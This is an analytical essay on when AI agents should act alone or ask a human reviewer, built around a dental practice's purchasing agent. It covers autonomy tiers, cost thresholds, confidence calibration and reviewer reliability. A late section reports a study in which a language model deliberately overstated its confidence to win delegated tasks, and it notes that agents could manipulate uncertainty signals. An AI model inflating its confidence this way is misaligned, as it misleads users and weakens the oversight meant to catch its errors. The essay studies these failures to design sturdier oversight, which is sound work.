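An organisation can't weigh all this afresh for every action, so most published frameworks sort actions into tiers beforehand. IMDA's framework describes a company, Dayos, that put an agent on its internal IT help desk. Dayos scored each type of request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it, then sorted the requests into three tiers. The agent handles about 60% of tickets, such as password resets and access requests, without an engineer. The person who sent the request confirms the proposed fix, and a reviewer audits a selection of these tickets biweekly. For another 30%, including failed connections between systems, the agent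 diagnoses the fault and an engineer must approve the repair. The agent may not touch the last 10%, which includes security changes and releases of live software.

These tiers are unusually concrete, but the lowest one relies on a loose definition of reversibility. Although an engineer can reset a password again, the company can't take back what an impostor read in the meantime. The impostor would also confirm that the fix worked, so that confirmation wouldn't reveal the problem.

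Other frameworks define their tiers mostly by example. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) would give AI full autonomy over low-risk activities such as data entry, require supervision for moderate-risk ones such as content moderation, and leave high-risk decisions such as the control of surgical robots to people. But changing a supplier's bank details is also data entry, and it is the most dangerous task anyone has given the dental practice's agent. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) states that "high-risk or low-confidence actions" may need human authorisation, but gives no figure for either risk or confidence.

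IMDA's framework has a similar difficulty. It recommends approval for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or atypical, and for any others the user chooses. It gives a number for one example of atypical behaviour, a delivery route twice as long as the median, but explains "high-stakes" only through examples such as editing sensitive data. Its examples of irreversible actions include payments, so someone who took the list literally would send every €180 order of masks to the manager. Elsewhere, the framework describes an agent that needs approval only for payments above a set amount, which is the rule the dental practice uses.

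Canada's federal government scores the impact of automated decision systems. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to complete an impact assessment before a system goes into production and to update it when the system's scope changes. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the score puts the project at one of four impact levels, which determines the safeguards it needs. An older version, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, described the range as running from "reversible and brief" to "irreversible and perpetual", which puts reversibility and duration on one scale. But a brief mistake can have effects that are hard to reverse. If the government wrongly stops someone's benefits for two months, it can repay the money, but by then the person may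 have lost their home. The score also covers a whole project, so it doesn't determine which of an agent's actions need approval.

Another approach is to require more proof of reliability as the stakes rise. Tran, Tran and Tran (2022), in *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems*, explain that under the American system-safety standard MIL-STD-882E, software with more autonomous control over a hazardous function requires more work to assure its reliability. This can reduce wrong actions without requiring a person to approve every action.

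*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule for deployed agents that a developer could program directly. The agent escalates to a human if its estimated chance of success is below a threshold, if the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or if the cost exceeds a spending limit. The rule is cautious because any one of these conditions is enough. But it uses the same confidence threshold for buying a box of masks as for paying a year's rent, and its list makes the agent escalate a misspelt email as well as a bank transfer, since neither can be undone.

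More tiers would reduce such anomalies. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), which sorts actions by reversibility and impact, warns that coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones become a burden to maintain. The other way to improve on a fixed threshold is to calculate the threshold from the stakes.

### When asking is worth its cost

Suppose the agent has prepared an action and can either carry it out or ask a reviewer first. Let p be the chance that the action is right and L the loss if a wrong one goes through. Asking takes resources worth c, mostly the reviewer's time. The reviewer stops a wrong action with probability d and refuses a right one with probability f. When the reviewer refuses a right action, the principal loses its value, B.

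If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it asks, the expected loss is c + (1 − p)(1 − d)L + pfB, because some wrong actions still get through and some right ones don't. Asking is better when the second amount is smaller than the first, which simplifies to

(1 − p)dL > c + pfB

The left side is the loss that the reviewer can be expected to prevent. The right side is the price of asking plus the value lost to mistaken refusals. Solving for p gives the autonomy threshold, the point at which the agent must stop acting alone:

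p < (dL − c) / (dL + fB)

If the reviewer never refuses a right action, f is 0 and the agent should ask when p < 1 − c/(dL).

For the dental practice, we assume c is €2, about four minutes of the manager's time at €30 an hour. The table compares a perfect reviewer with one who stops 13.6% of wrong actions, a rate taken from a test of people approving an agent's actions.

| Loss if a wrong order goes through | Ask below this p, perfect reviewer | Ask below this p, reviewer who stops 13.6% |
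| --- | --- | --- |
| €10 | 0.8 | Never ask |
| €1,000 | 0.998 | about 0.985 |
| €50,000 | 0.99996 | about 0.9997 |

With €10 at stake, an agent that is 90% sure should go ahead without asking even a perfect reviewer, because the reviewer's time is worth more than the expected saving of €1. The weaker reviewer would save at most €1.36 even if the agent were certain to be wrong, so asking that person is never worthwhile at this stake. It can be worthwhile only when the loss exceeds c/d, about €14.70.

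Mistaken refusals lower the threshold further. If the manager refuses 5% of correct orders and each mistaken refusal costs the practice €100, the threshold at €1,000 falls from 0.998 to 0.993 for a manager who catches every wrong order, and from 0.985 to 0.950 for one who catches 13.6% of them.

Chow derived the simplest version of this rule in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) for pattern-recognition systems, such as machines that read printed characters. Such a machine can name a character or reject it and leave it to be handled another way, often by a person. As *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* describes the rule, the machine should abstain when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from rejecting. The condition above reduces to this rule, (1 − p)L > c, when d = 1 and f = 0. Chow also worked out how the error rate and the rejection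 rate are related, so a designer can tell how many more rejections a lower error rate would require.

Chow's rule assigns a fixed loss to each rejection, so it has no separate term for how well rejected characters are handled afterward. Lonkar adds one for software that reads financial documents. Under Lonkar's rule, a person should review a figure if its chance of being correct is below 1 − r − c/L, where r is the chance that the figure is still wrong after review. This matches the threshold above if r equals (1 − p)(1 − d), the chance that the software gets the figure wrong and the reviewer then misses the mistake. But Lonkar treats r as a fixed property of the review, which allows for reviewers who introduce mistakes of their own. If the software gets 99% of figures right and 2% are wrong after review, the company should use the software's figures without review, even if review is free.

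### A weak reviewer leaves the danger in place

A weak reviewer lowers the threshold, so the agent asks less often. The threshold is based only on whether asking is better than acting alone, and neither may be good enough, so a worse safeguard does not necessarily justify more autonomy.

If an order has a 95% chance of being right and €1,000 at stake, acting alone carries an expected loss of €50. With the reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors, that falls to €43.20, plus €2 for asking. Asking is the better choice, but after the cost of the manager's time, it cuts the practice's expected loss by less than a tenth. An owner who sees the manager approve every such order may well believe that she has eliminated the risk. If the reviewer never stops anything, the AI's best strategy in the game-theoretic model of *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) is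 never to ask, even though the harm that oversight could have prevented remains. Asking costs something, and the person would not step in anyway.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) considers the option of doing nothing, as well as acting and asking. Its test case was LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut could fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing. Each option's expected utility is the average of its value if the user wants help and its value if not, weighted by that probability. Acting is best if the user wants help and worst if not. Asking usually falls between acting and doing nothing in both cases. Plotted against the probability, the expected utilities form three straight lines, with two thresholds where they cross.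 The program does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one.

The thresholds depend on the circumstances. An unwanted calendar is more annoying to someone absorbed in other work, so the program should need stronger evidence before opening one. A user in a hurry loses more if the program fails to help, so the program should act on weaker evidence. LookOut's users could change the utilities or set both thresholds themselves.

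The same three options change the result for the dental practice. Suppose that a right order is worth €100, a wrong one loses €1,000, and the reviewer never refuses a right one. With a perfect reviewer, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being right is between 2% and 99.8%. With the reviewer who catches only 13.6% of wrong orders, it should ask only between about 90% and 98.5%, and drop the order below 90%. A weak reviewer therefore justifies letting the agent act without asking at a slightly lower chance of being right, but it also means dropping many orders that would be worth sending to a perfect reviewer.

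The owner can also lower the stakes, which will often do more good than adding an approval step. If she switches to a supplier that accepts returns, a wrong order might cost €50 in postage and wasted time. If the agent is 95% likely to be right, the expected loss without a reviewer falls to €2.50, compared with €45.20 with the weak reviewer. Horvitz similarly recommended that a program do less, but do it correctly, when it is unsure. If LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it showed the user the whole week. The agent could order one box of the new gloves before ordering forty.

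Delaying an order helps only if someone or something checks it in the meantime. If the supplier dispatches at five o'clock, the practice has all afternoon to cancel. A message to the practice doesn't help if nobody reads it before then, but a program could use the time to compare the glove size with previous orders.

Adding a second reviewer gives less protection than people might expect. If two reviewers each independently stop 13.6% of wrong orders, together they will stop about 25%. If both look at the same total on the same screen, they will tend to miss the same mistakes and so stop fewer. A second reviewer who checks the order against the shelves in the stockroom is a better choice than one who approves it from the same screen.

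Sometimes the best answer is to ban the action. If a wrong order could lose €50,000 and a right one is still worth only €100, then with the 13.6% reviewer the agent would have to be about 99.8% sure before the order was worth proposing. The owner loses little by withholding the power entirely, as she did with suppliers' bank details. (People may have reasons to reserve a decision that have nothing to do with expected losses.)

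### Losses without a price, and losses to other people

The calculation needs a figure for L, and any figure for a patient's allergic reaction is open to dispute. Whether the owner values the reaction at €100,000 or €10 million, the threshold for a perfect reviewer is above 0.9999, so in practice the agent should always ask before doing anything that could cause one. The figure matters much more in deciding whether to allow the action at all after a fallible review, because the losses from errors the reviewer misses are proportional to it.

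Lonkar suggests limiting how often critical mistakes occur instead of putting a value on each one. An organisation sets a maximum error rate for each kind, such as a wrong payment amount or a lost minus sign, and software that exceeds any of these limits may not act alone, however good it is at everything else. An average score would not be enough, because a simple proof shows that on any weighted average of several abilities, a system that always fails at the critical one can outscore a system that is mediocre at all of them. Setting the limits still takes a value judgement, since somebody has to decide whether one wrong payment in a thousand is tolerable.

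L also has to include losses to people outside the practice. Suppose the agent emails a patient's treatment history to the wrong address. The owner may only have to make an awkward phone call to apologize, while the patient has permanently lost some privacy. If the owner counts only her own loss, the calculation will result in too much autonomy for the agent, especially when the patient is unlikely to complain. Even if she counts every loss, the calculation still allows the practice's saved time to offset the patient's loss. The patient never agreed to that exchange, which is a good reason to set a limit here even when the loss can be estimated.

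### Large actions made of small ones

A threshold applied to each action separately is easy to avoid, deliberately or not. An agent that may not spend €1,000 without approval can place a hundred orders of €10, none of which, according to the table, it should ask the weak reviewer about. If each order has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the total expected loss is €50, less than the €200 it would cost to ask about every order. But if the agent has misread the glove size, all hundred orders are wrong and the practice loses €1,000. The agent should therefore apply the threshold to the whole plan and ask once, with €1,000 at stake. The practice has a monthly cap for the same reason.

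Small mistakes can also feed later ones. IMDA gives the example of a supply-chain agent that invents a stock figure, after which later steps order far too much or too little. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this effect in a simple model of the share of actions, a, that an agent takes without review. The expected cost per action is

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

where c is the cost of one review, h the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β the rate at which mistakes spread through other unreviewed actions. If β is 0, the answer is all or nothing: review everything when h exceeds c, and otherwise review nothing. If mistakes spread, some review pays even when the harm from a single action is less than the cost of checking it. In the book's illustrations, the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions when the harm is a third of the review cost,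 and almost all of them when it is 80%. These figures come from chosen values, not from data on real agents. But they do identify a cost that the threshold for a single action leaves out, so an owner who relies on such a threshold should at least check a sample of the small orders.

### One reviewer, many agents

The cost of asking can also rise above €2. If five agents share one manager, each question delays the other four. If that delay raises c to €10, the threshold at €1,000 falls from 0.998 to 0.99 for a perfect reviewer and from 0.985 to about 0.93 for the weak one.

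*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this situation, with purchasing agents as the running example. Each agent lacks a piece of information, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. It can search old records, ask the one manager all the agents share, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask early, because it can keep busy while it waits. The best question for the manager to answer first depends on all the questions waiting, so no ranking that scores each agent separately is always best.

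Their own method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. Over 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the optimum, and it cut costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules. But the model assumes that the manager's answers are always correct, so it accounts for tasks waiting for the manager's attention but not for mistakes the manager makes when tired.

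Some organisations respond to a long review queue by having agents ask less often. Wang and colleagues mention OpenTable, which can adjust the thresholds at which its customer-service agents escalate when staffing is tight. This is sensible for routine booking questions, but for critical actions it makes the safeguard weakest on the busiest days, when staff also have the least time to notice a mistake. Lonkar proposes that the organisation set its error limits and review capacity in advance, then look for a threshold that satisfies both. If none exists, the system doesn't qualify to act alone, and the dental practice would have to give the manager more time or the agent less to do.

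### Rare catastrophes

Expected loss is the least reliable guide where the stakes are highest. Suppose an action has a one-in-100,000 chance of costing the practice €1 million. The expected loss is €10, so it is worth spending €2 to ask a perfect reviewer. The reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors would save only €1.36 on average, so under the formula the agent should go ahead without asking. That might suit a company with a thousand dental practices, which can absorb such a loss and average it over many actions. The same loss would bankrupt an owner with one practice, so she has good reason to rule out the action even though its expected loss is only €10.

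She also can't confirm from a clean record that the chance of an error is so small. Lonkar calculates that a tester needs about 2,995 independent trials without an error to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a thousand. Invoices from the same supplier are not independent, because software that misreads one will probably misread the next, so the real number is higher. Even establishing the 0.998 threshold for a €1,000 loss would take about 1,500 orders without an error, or nearly three years at the dental practice's ten orders a week.

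## How far an agent's confidence can decide when it acts alone

The thresholds so far all assume that p, the chance that an action is right, is known. The owner of the dental practice can estimate what the manager's time costs and how much money a wrong order would lose, but she doesn't have a probability that each of next week's orders is right. That probability usually comes from the agent, and an agent that overstates it will skip questions it ought to ask. How far she can rely on p depends on where it comes from and what it is the probability of.

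### Where the number comes from

The confidence measure that takes the least computation uses the model's *token probabilities*. A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next one. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a proposed action gives the probability of the whole sequence, so three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give 0.684. Long sequences nearly always score low, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which is about 0.88 here. Both figures measure how predictable the wording was, which is only loosely related to whether the action is right. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different sequences with the same meaning, so the probabilities can be low even when the model has no doubt about the answer.

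A developer can also ask the agent to give its confidence as a *stated percentage*. This works with any model, but the percentage is generated text and may not match the agent's success rate unless the model was trained to make it match. Alternatively, the developer can ask the model whether the action succeeded, true or false, and use the probability of the token "True" as the confidence.

*Agreement among repeated attempts* requires running the task several times with some randomness. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) compares two runs by dividing the number of kinds of action they share by the number that appear in either. If one run searches and pays, while another searches, emails the supplier and pays, their agreement is two thirds. This measures consistency, so an agent that misreads a label the same way every time will still score perfectly. The repeats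 also need a test copy of the supplier's website, because otherwise each run that pays will place a real order for gloves.

A *separately trained estimator* learns from past runs whose outcomes are known. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) describes one that uses patterns across a whole run, such as how the model's confidence changes from step to step. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) instead trained estimators on the model's internal activity. These predicted success better than measures based on the generated text, in tests of three fairly small models on programming and database tasks. But customers of a commercial model usually can't see its internal activity.

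*Conformal prediction* produces a set of answers with a guarantee. Suppose the agent must work out a glove size from an ambiguous note. The owner takes 99 old notes for which she knows the right size. For each, she records one minus the probability that the agent gave to the right size, and she takes the 90th smallest of these scores as the cut-off. For a new note, the agent keeps every size that scores no higher than the cut-off. It places the order if exactly one size is left, and otherwise it asks. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) describes the general method for question answering, and *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) adapts it into a rule for deciding whether to answer or abstain.

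The set will contain the right size at least 90% of the time, provided the old and new notes are *exchangeable*, which roughly means that they could have arrived in any order. But the 90% is an average over all notes, and accuracy can be lower on those where the set contains only one size, which are the notes on which the agent acts alone. Notes from a supplier with different size labels would break the exchangeability assumption. The later steps of an agent's run also break it, because each depends on what the agent did before.

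Bouchard and Chauhan tested token probabilities, self-assessment and agreement with five models on four sets of tool-use tasks, including airline and telecom customer service. They scored each measure by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. No measure was reliable in every setting. Self-assessment was the best low-compute option in most settings, and agreement was often better but needed three extra runs per task. How well token probabilities worked depended heavily on how the researchers combined them. For the model Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, averaging over all the turns gave 0.73, but using only the first turn gave 0.23, meaning that failures usually got higher confidence than successes.

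### Confidence about what?

When the agent orders gloves, it might be confident of a fact it can check on the supplier's page, such as whether the gloves are latex-free. It might be confident in a forecast that the order will go through, which depends on the supplier's website as much as on the agent. Or it might be confident that the manager wants those gloves, which it can't find out by searching if nobody has written it down.

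A single percentage doesn't show whether the agent lacks knowledge or the request is ambiguous, and the two call for different responses. Lin and colleagues match missing knowledge with looking up the fact or handing over the decision, and an ambiguous request with asking the user. Agreement among attempts is especially weak evidence about what someone wants. If the agent assumes every time that the practice prefers the cheapest brand, all four runs will agree and may all be wrong.

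The p in the threshold must account for everything that could make the order wrong. If the agent is 99% sure of the material, 98% sure that the payment will work and 80% sure that the manager wants the brand, p is at most 80%.

### Calibration and selective prediction

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and actual success. If s is the stated confidence, a calibrated agent satisfies

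Pr(action is right | s = x) = x

for every value x that it reports. To measure how far an agent falls short, researchers usually group its actions by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its success rate. The *expected calibration error* is the average of these gaps, weighted by the size of each group.

An agent's confidence scores need to be calibrated, but they also need to rank good orders above bad ones, which AUROC measures. An agent that is right on 95% of orders and reports 95% confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the manager choose which orders to check.

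*Selective prediction* uses that ranking. The agent acts alone when its confidence passes a cut-off and hands over the rest. Raising the cut-off reduces *coverage*, the share of cases it handles alone, and if the ranking is good it also reduces the error rate among them. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, calculate the reliability of the agent and its reviewer together as

R = k·a + (1 − k)·h

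where k is the coverage, a is the agent's accuracy on the cases it handles alone, and h is the reviewer's accuracy on the others. The table uses invented figures for the dental practice and assumes that the manager gets 90% of his cases right.

| Share the agent handles alone | Wrong among those | Wrong overall, including the manager's cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 5% | 5% |
| 80% | 2% | 3.6% |
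| 50% | 0.5% | 5.25% |

Handing the manager the fifth of orders the agent is least certain about helps, because the agent gets only 83% of those right. Handing over the next 30% makes things worse, because the agent would get 95.5% of them right and the manager gets 90%. A stricter cut-off always makes the agent's own record look better, so an owner who watches only that record could keep tightening the cut-off after it stops helping.

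Two agents with nearly the same accuracy can also need different amounts of supervision. Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records, which asked questions such as whether a patient in intensive care developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the audits and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To reach a target of 76% for the agent and reviewer together, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to a person and Sonnet 5 had to send 29.6%.

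### When the person would do better

In *learning to defer*, the system estimates the person's chance of being right as well as its own. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) describes early versions that compared the two confidences and deferred when the human's was higher. The system needs examples of each expert's decisions, with the right answers, and these are difficult to get. A model of one expert may not fit the next, so when the manager leaves, the practice has to collect new examples from his replacement.

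Giving the whole decision to either the agent or the person can also be a mistake. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) constructs cases in which the machine sees one relevant feature and the human sees another, so neither can reliably find the answer alone. An agent ordering gloves may know the stock and the prices, while the manager knows that two new hygienists start on Monday. If the agent hands him the whole order, he has to work out the prices again. It would do better to ask him how many staff will need gloves next week and then finish the order itself.

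An agent must also decide when to give up. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, treats this as an optimal-stopping problem. The agent keeps updating an estimate of its chance of success and hands over the work when the estimate falls below a threshold, which changes as the work goes on. Shaikh's system hands over to a stronger model, but the same reasoning applies to handing over to a person, provided that the estimate is sound. Shaikh fits the estimate to past runs with known results because raw token probabilities are not a reliable substitute.

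### What a small overstatement costs

Suppose the manager is away, so each question interrupts the owner while she is treating a patient and costs €20. A wrong order loses €1,000, and the owner always answers correctly. The threshold is then 1 − 20/1,000, or 0.98. The agent reports 0.99 and acts alone, but it is right only 95% of the time. It loses an average of €50 per order, while asking would have cost €20. Overstating its confidence by four percentage points has more than doubled the cost, and the problem is easy to miss because 19 orders in 20 are fine.

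DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that a systematic bias in either direction raises the expected loss under this rule. They also had eight language models predict human decisions about hotel bookings, loans, online comments and films. Each prompt included a clue with a stated accuracy, and the model either implemented its prediction or escalated it. GPT-5-mini was as likely to implement as to escalate when the clue was about 53% accurate. For GPT-5-nano, from the same family, that point was 91%, and Llama 3.3 70B escalated more often than not even when the clue was almost certain to be right.

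The researchers inferred the models' estimates of their own accuracy from how often the models escalated without the clue. These estimates were too high in 66% of the conditions tested. Averages hid some of the worst errors. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was 80% and its actual accuracy was 78%, but its estimates in individual conditions ranged from 38 points too low, on loans, to 27 points too high, on toxic comments.

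Instructions helped somewhat. When the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the penalty for escalating, GPT-5-mini chose the option with the lower expected penalty 64.7% of the time by default, and 87.1% once it was told the penalties and had more room to reason. After fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly almost every time, but it read the accuracy from the clue. Without the clue, it invented accuracy figures and its score dropped to about 84%. The training taught it to apply the threshold, which is the easy part, but the owner would still have to find p.

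### Confidence over many steps

The chance of an error grows over a long task. If each step has a 0.1% chance of going wrong and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one error in 200 steps is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. At 1% per step, it is about 87%. An agent can therefore be right to report 99.9% confidence at every step and still have about an 18% chance of making a mistake somewhere in the task.

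Real steps are not independent, so multiplying their probabilities can mislead. Lin and colleagues give the example of two steps that both succeed if the same coin lands heads. Each has a 50% chance, and the product is 25%, but the true chance that both succeed is 50%. If one step needed heads and the other tails, the true chance would be zero. The same problem appeared when Qwen3.5-9B worked through simulated household chores in the ALFWorld test. Multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps predicted that 49% of runs would get that far without a wrong step, but 62% did. Agents can also recover from some mistakes, but here only 10% of the runs containing an error succeeded. The model's average stated confidence at its first error was 86%.

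Asking for a forecast of the whole task avoids the multiplication, but the forecasts in these runs were poor. In the first ten steps, Qwen3.5-9B put its chance of finishing the chore 12 points too low. In steps 41 to 50, when most of the remaining runs would end in failure, it was 42 points too high. A simple forecast from the step number alone did better. Llama-3.1-8B's forecasts had an AUROC of 0.29, so its confidence tended to be higher in the runs that failed. Recalibrating them reduced the calibration error to zero, but only by giving nearly every run the same forecast.

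Larger models were overconfident too. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three larger models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks, then asked a second agent built on the same model whether each solution was correct.

| Model | Average forecast of success | Actual success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
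| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The reviewing agents usually became less confident as they watched a run progress, but their confidence fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. Telling them to look for bugs before estimating helped more, cutting the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Opus 4.5. With this instruction, GPT-5.2-Codex lowered all its forecasts by about the same amount, which a developer could have done by correcting them afterwards. The other two agents' forecasts fell more for failed solutions than for successful ones, although with 100 tasks that difference could be due to chance.

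Training can improve an agent's forecasts of its own success. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, according to how well its confidence at each step matched the task's eventual outcome. The main reward was 1 − (s − Y)², where s is the agent's stated confidence and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The agent's average reward under this formula is highest when it reports its true chance of success. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent could recognise from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it had more trouble distinguishing good and bad attempts at the same task. Its confidence is therefore more useful for deciding which tasks to hand over at the start than for noticing that a particular attempt has gone wrong.

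### Do agents ask at the right time?

An agent can judge its own abilities reasonably well and still not notice that its instructions are incomplete. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five pieces of essential information in each of 300 software and database tasks. The agent could ask a simulated person questions, but the person answered only those aimed at one of these gaps. The table shows the share of database tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts, and how many of the gaps its questions covered.

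| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% |

On the software tasks, no model solved more than 9.4% when it had to ask for missing information. The test is severe, because overlooking a single gap makes a task practically impossible, and most everyday instructions have fewer gaps. But the missing information was ordinary, such as how short a "quick" pit stop has to be. Asking more questions would not fix everything, since only 36% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's questions on the database tasks were relevant to a gap.

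The agent also can't ask all its questions at the start. When Trinh and colleagues let Opus 4.6 read the task but not explore the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%, because most gaps became visible only once the work was under way.

Clarification can come too late to help. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured this by supplying missing information at set points in a task. In one set of tool-use tasks where the goal was unclear, the chance of at least one success in three attempts was 40% without clarification. It rose to 78% when clarification came a tenth of the way through, but clarification no longer helped by 70% of the way through. Supplying missing input data, such as which file to use, helped until about halfway. For the dental practice, this suggests the agent should settle what the order is for before comparing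 prices, and can leave the delivery address until later.

The agents did not follow any such schedule. In 100 sessions each on incomplete office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked something in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through. The software around the model also matters. *AM-Bench* (2026), which adapts 48 tasks to compare models in different agent programs, found that the same change of program could help one model and harm another. A practice may therefore learn little about the agent it buys from a test of the model alone.

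Developers have since replaced most of the models in these experiments, and newer ones may well do better. But the differences between models, and between tasks for the same model, are still a good reason to measure an agent on the work it will do.

### Should an agent set its own leash?

If an agent acts alone whenever it reports enough confidence, it partly decides how much supervision it gets. The experiments above show that its stated confidence can be wrong even when it isn't trying to mislead. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that other people can also seriously distort stated confidence by deliberately altering the inputs. And the agent may misstate its confidence on purpose if something rewards it for being trusted.

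*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an agent that reports its confidence strategically. The agent knows its chance of success on a task and reports it as high or low. The user then decides whether to delegate the task, and if she does, the agent earns a fee whether or not it succeeds. Honest reporting is not stable. If the user took every report as honest, she would put a failure after a "high" report down to bad luck, so the agent would lose nothing by reporting "high" when its chance was low.

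They then had a language model play the agent and told it its true chances of success. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. On real mathematics questions, where it had to judge its chances for itself, its average confidence was 10 points above its accuracy when asked directly and 19 points above it in the game. The gap in confidence between its right and wrong answers also halved. The researchers calculated that the measured strategy eliminated 68% of what the user could have gained from delegating. A user who knew exactly how the agent exaggerated could recover less than a third of that loss, because the reports no longer contained the information she needed.

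The incentive here came from the game, and a purchasing agent doesn't collect a fee for each order. But Arghal and colleagues argue that training on human feedback could unintentionally create a similar incentive. Their result shows what a model may do when it is rewarded for confidence, which is reason enough not to make the agent's reported confidence the only safeguard.

One remedy is to take the confidence estimate from something other than the agent, such as an estimator trained on past runs. This removes the agent's most direct way to inflate the estimate, but an outside estimate may not be independent of the agent's own. When Kaddour and colleagues asked their three models to forecast success before starting work, all three gave the same verdict on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared verdicts were right. Lin and colleagues also warn that rewarding an agent for its uncertainty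 signal may teach it to manipulate the signal without fixing the underlying errors. An estimator used to train the agent is therefore a less trustworthy check on it.

An organisation can also test the agent on cases with known answers. Chatrath and colleagues choose the confidence cut-off on one set of cases, then test it unchanged on a separate set. It passes only if the lower end of the confidence interval for reliability clears the target. If it fails, the organisation may not adjust the cut-off and test again on the same cases. The owner could do a rough version with 200 old orders. An agent that is right 99% of the time would make about two mistakes and one that is right 95% of the time about ten, so she would probably notice the overstatement that was costing her €50 an order. She would learn less about orders unlike any in her files, and she would have to repeat the test whenever the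 agent's supplier changed the model.

The most robust reply is to let the agent's confidence tighten its limits but never loosen them. The €500 limit, the monthly cap and the ban on editing bank details then apply whatever confidence the agent reports. Within those limits, the agent must still ask when its confidence is low. If it overstates its confidence, it can skip only that extra check, so the owner should choose limits she could accept even if it reported 100% every time. If her test shows that the agent is right on 95% of orders and a question costs €20, acting alone is cheaper than asking only when a wrong order would lose less than €400. She can restrict unsupervised orders to those that would lose less than that, and raise the limit herself if later tests go well.

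## Whether a person who approves is making the decision

Under the owner's limits, the manager of the dental practice handles the hard cases. He approves or refuses the €900 orders and answers the agent when its confidence is low. The thresholds so far depend on only two facts about him, how often he stops a wrong order and how often he refuses a right one. If he stops hardly any wrong orders, the agent is in practice making the decisions, even though he approves the orders.

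An approval is a decision to the extent that the person would have rejected a worse proposal. A manager who approves gloves in the right size has decided something only if he would have refused the wrong size. Economists make a similar distinction between *formal authority*, the right to decide, and *real authority*, effective control over the result. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) draw on that work in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, to warn that people tend to ratify proposals somebody else has prepared.

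### What an approval needs

The manager's answer can depend on the quality of the order only if he has competence, time, attention, a real option to refuse, and information that doesn't come from the agent.

The request for the €900 order shows the size, the stock and the forecast, but the agent wrote all of it. If the agent misread the size on an old box, everything in the request will be consistent with that mistake. The manager can catch it only by checking something independent, such as the shelf. People may not notice when they lack such a comparison. In an Anthropic experiment, agents built on a stronger and a weaker model traded on people's behalf. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, people with the weaker agents got worse prices, but the two groups rated the fairness of their deals almost the same, at 4.06 and 4.05.

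A longer request from the agent would not solve this. Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, warn that too much information can tire people so much that they leave the work to the machine and stop feeling responsible for it.

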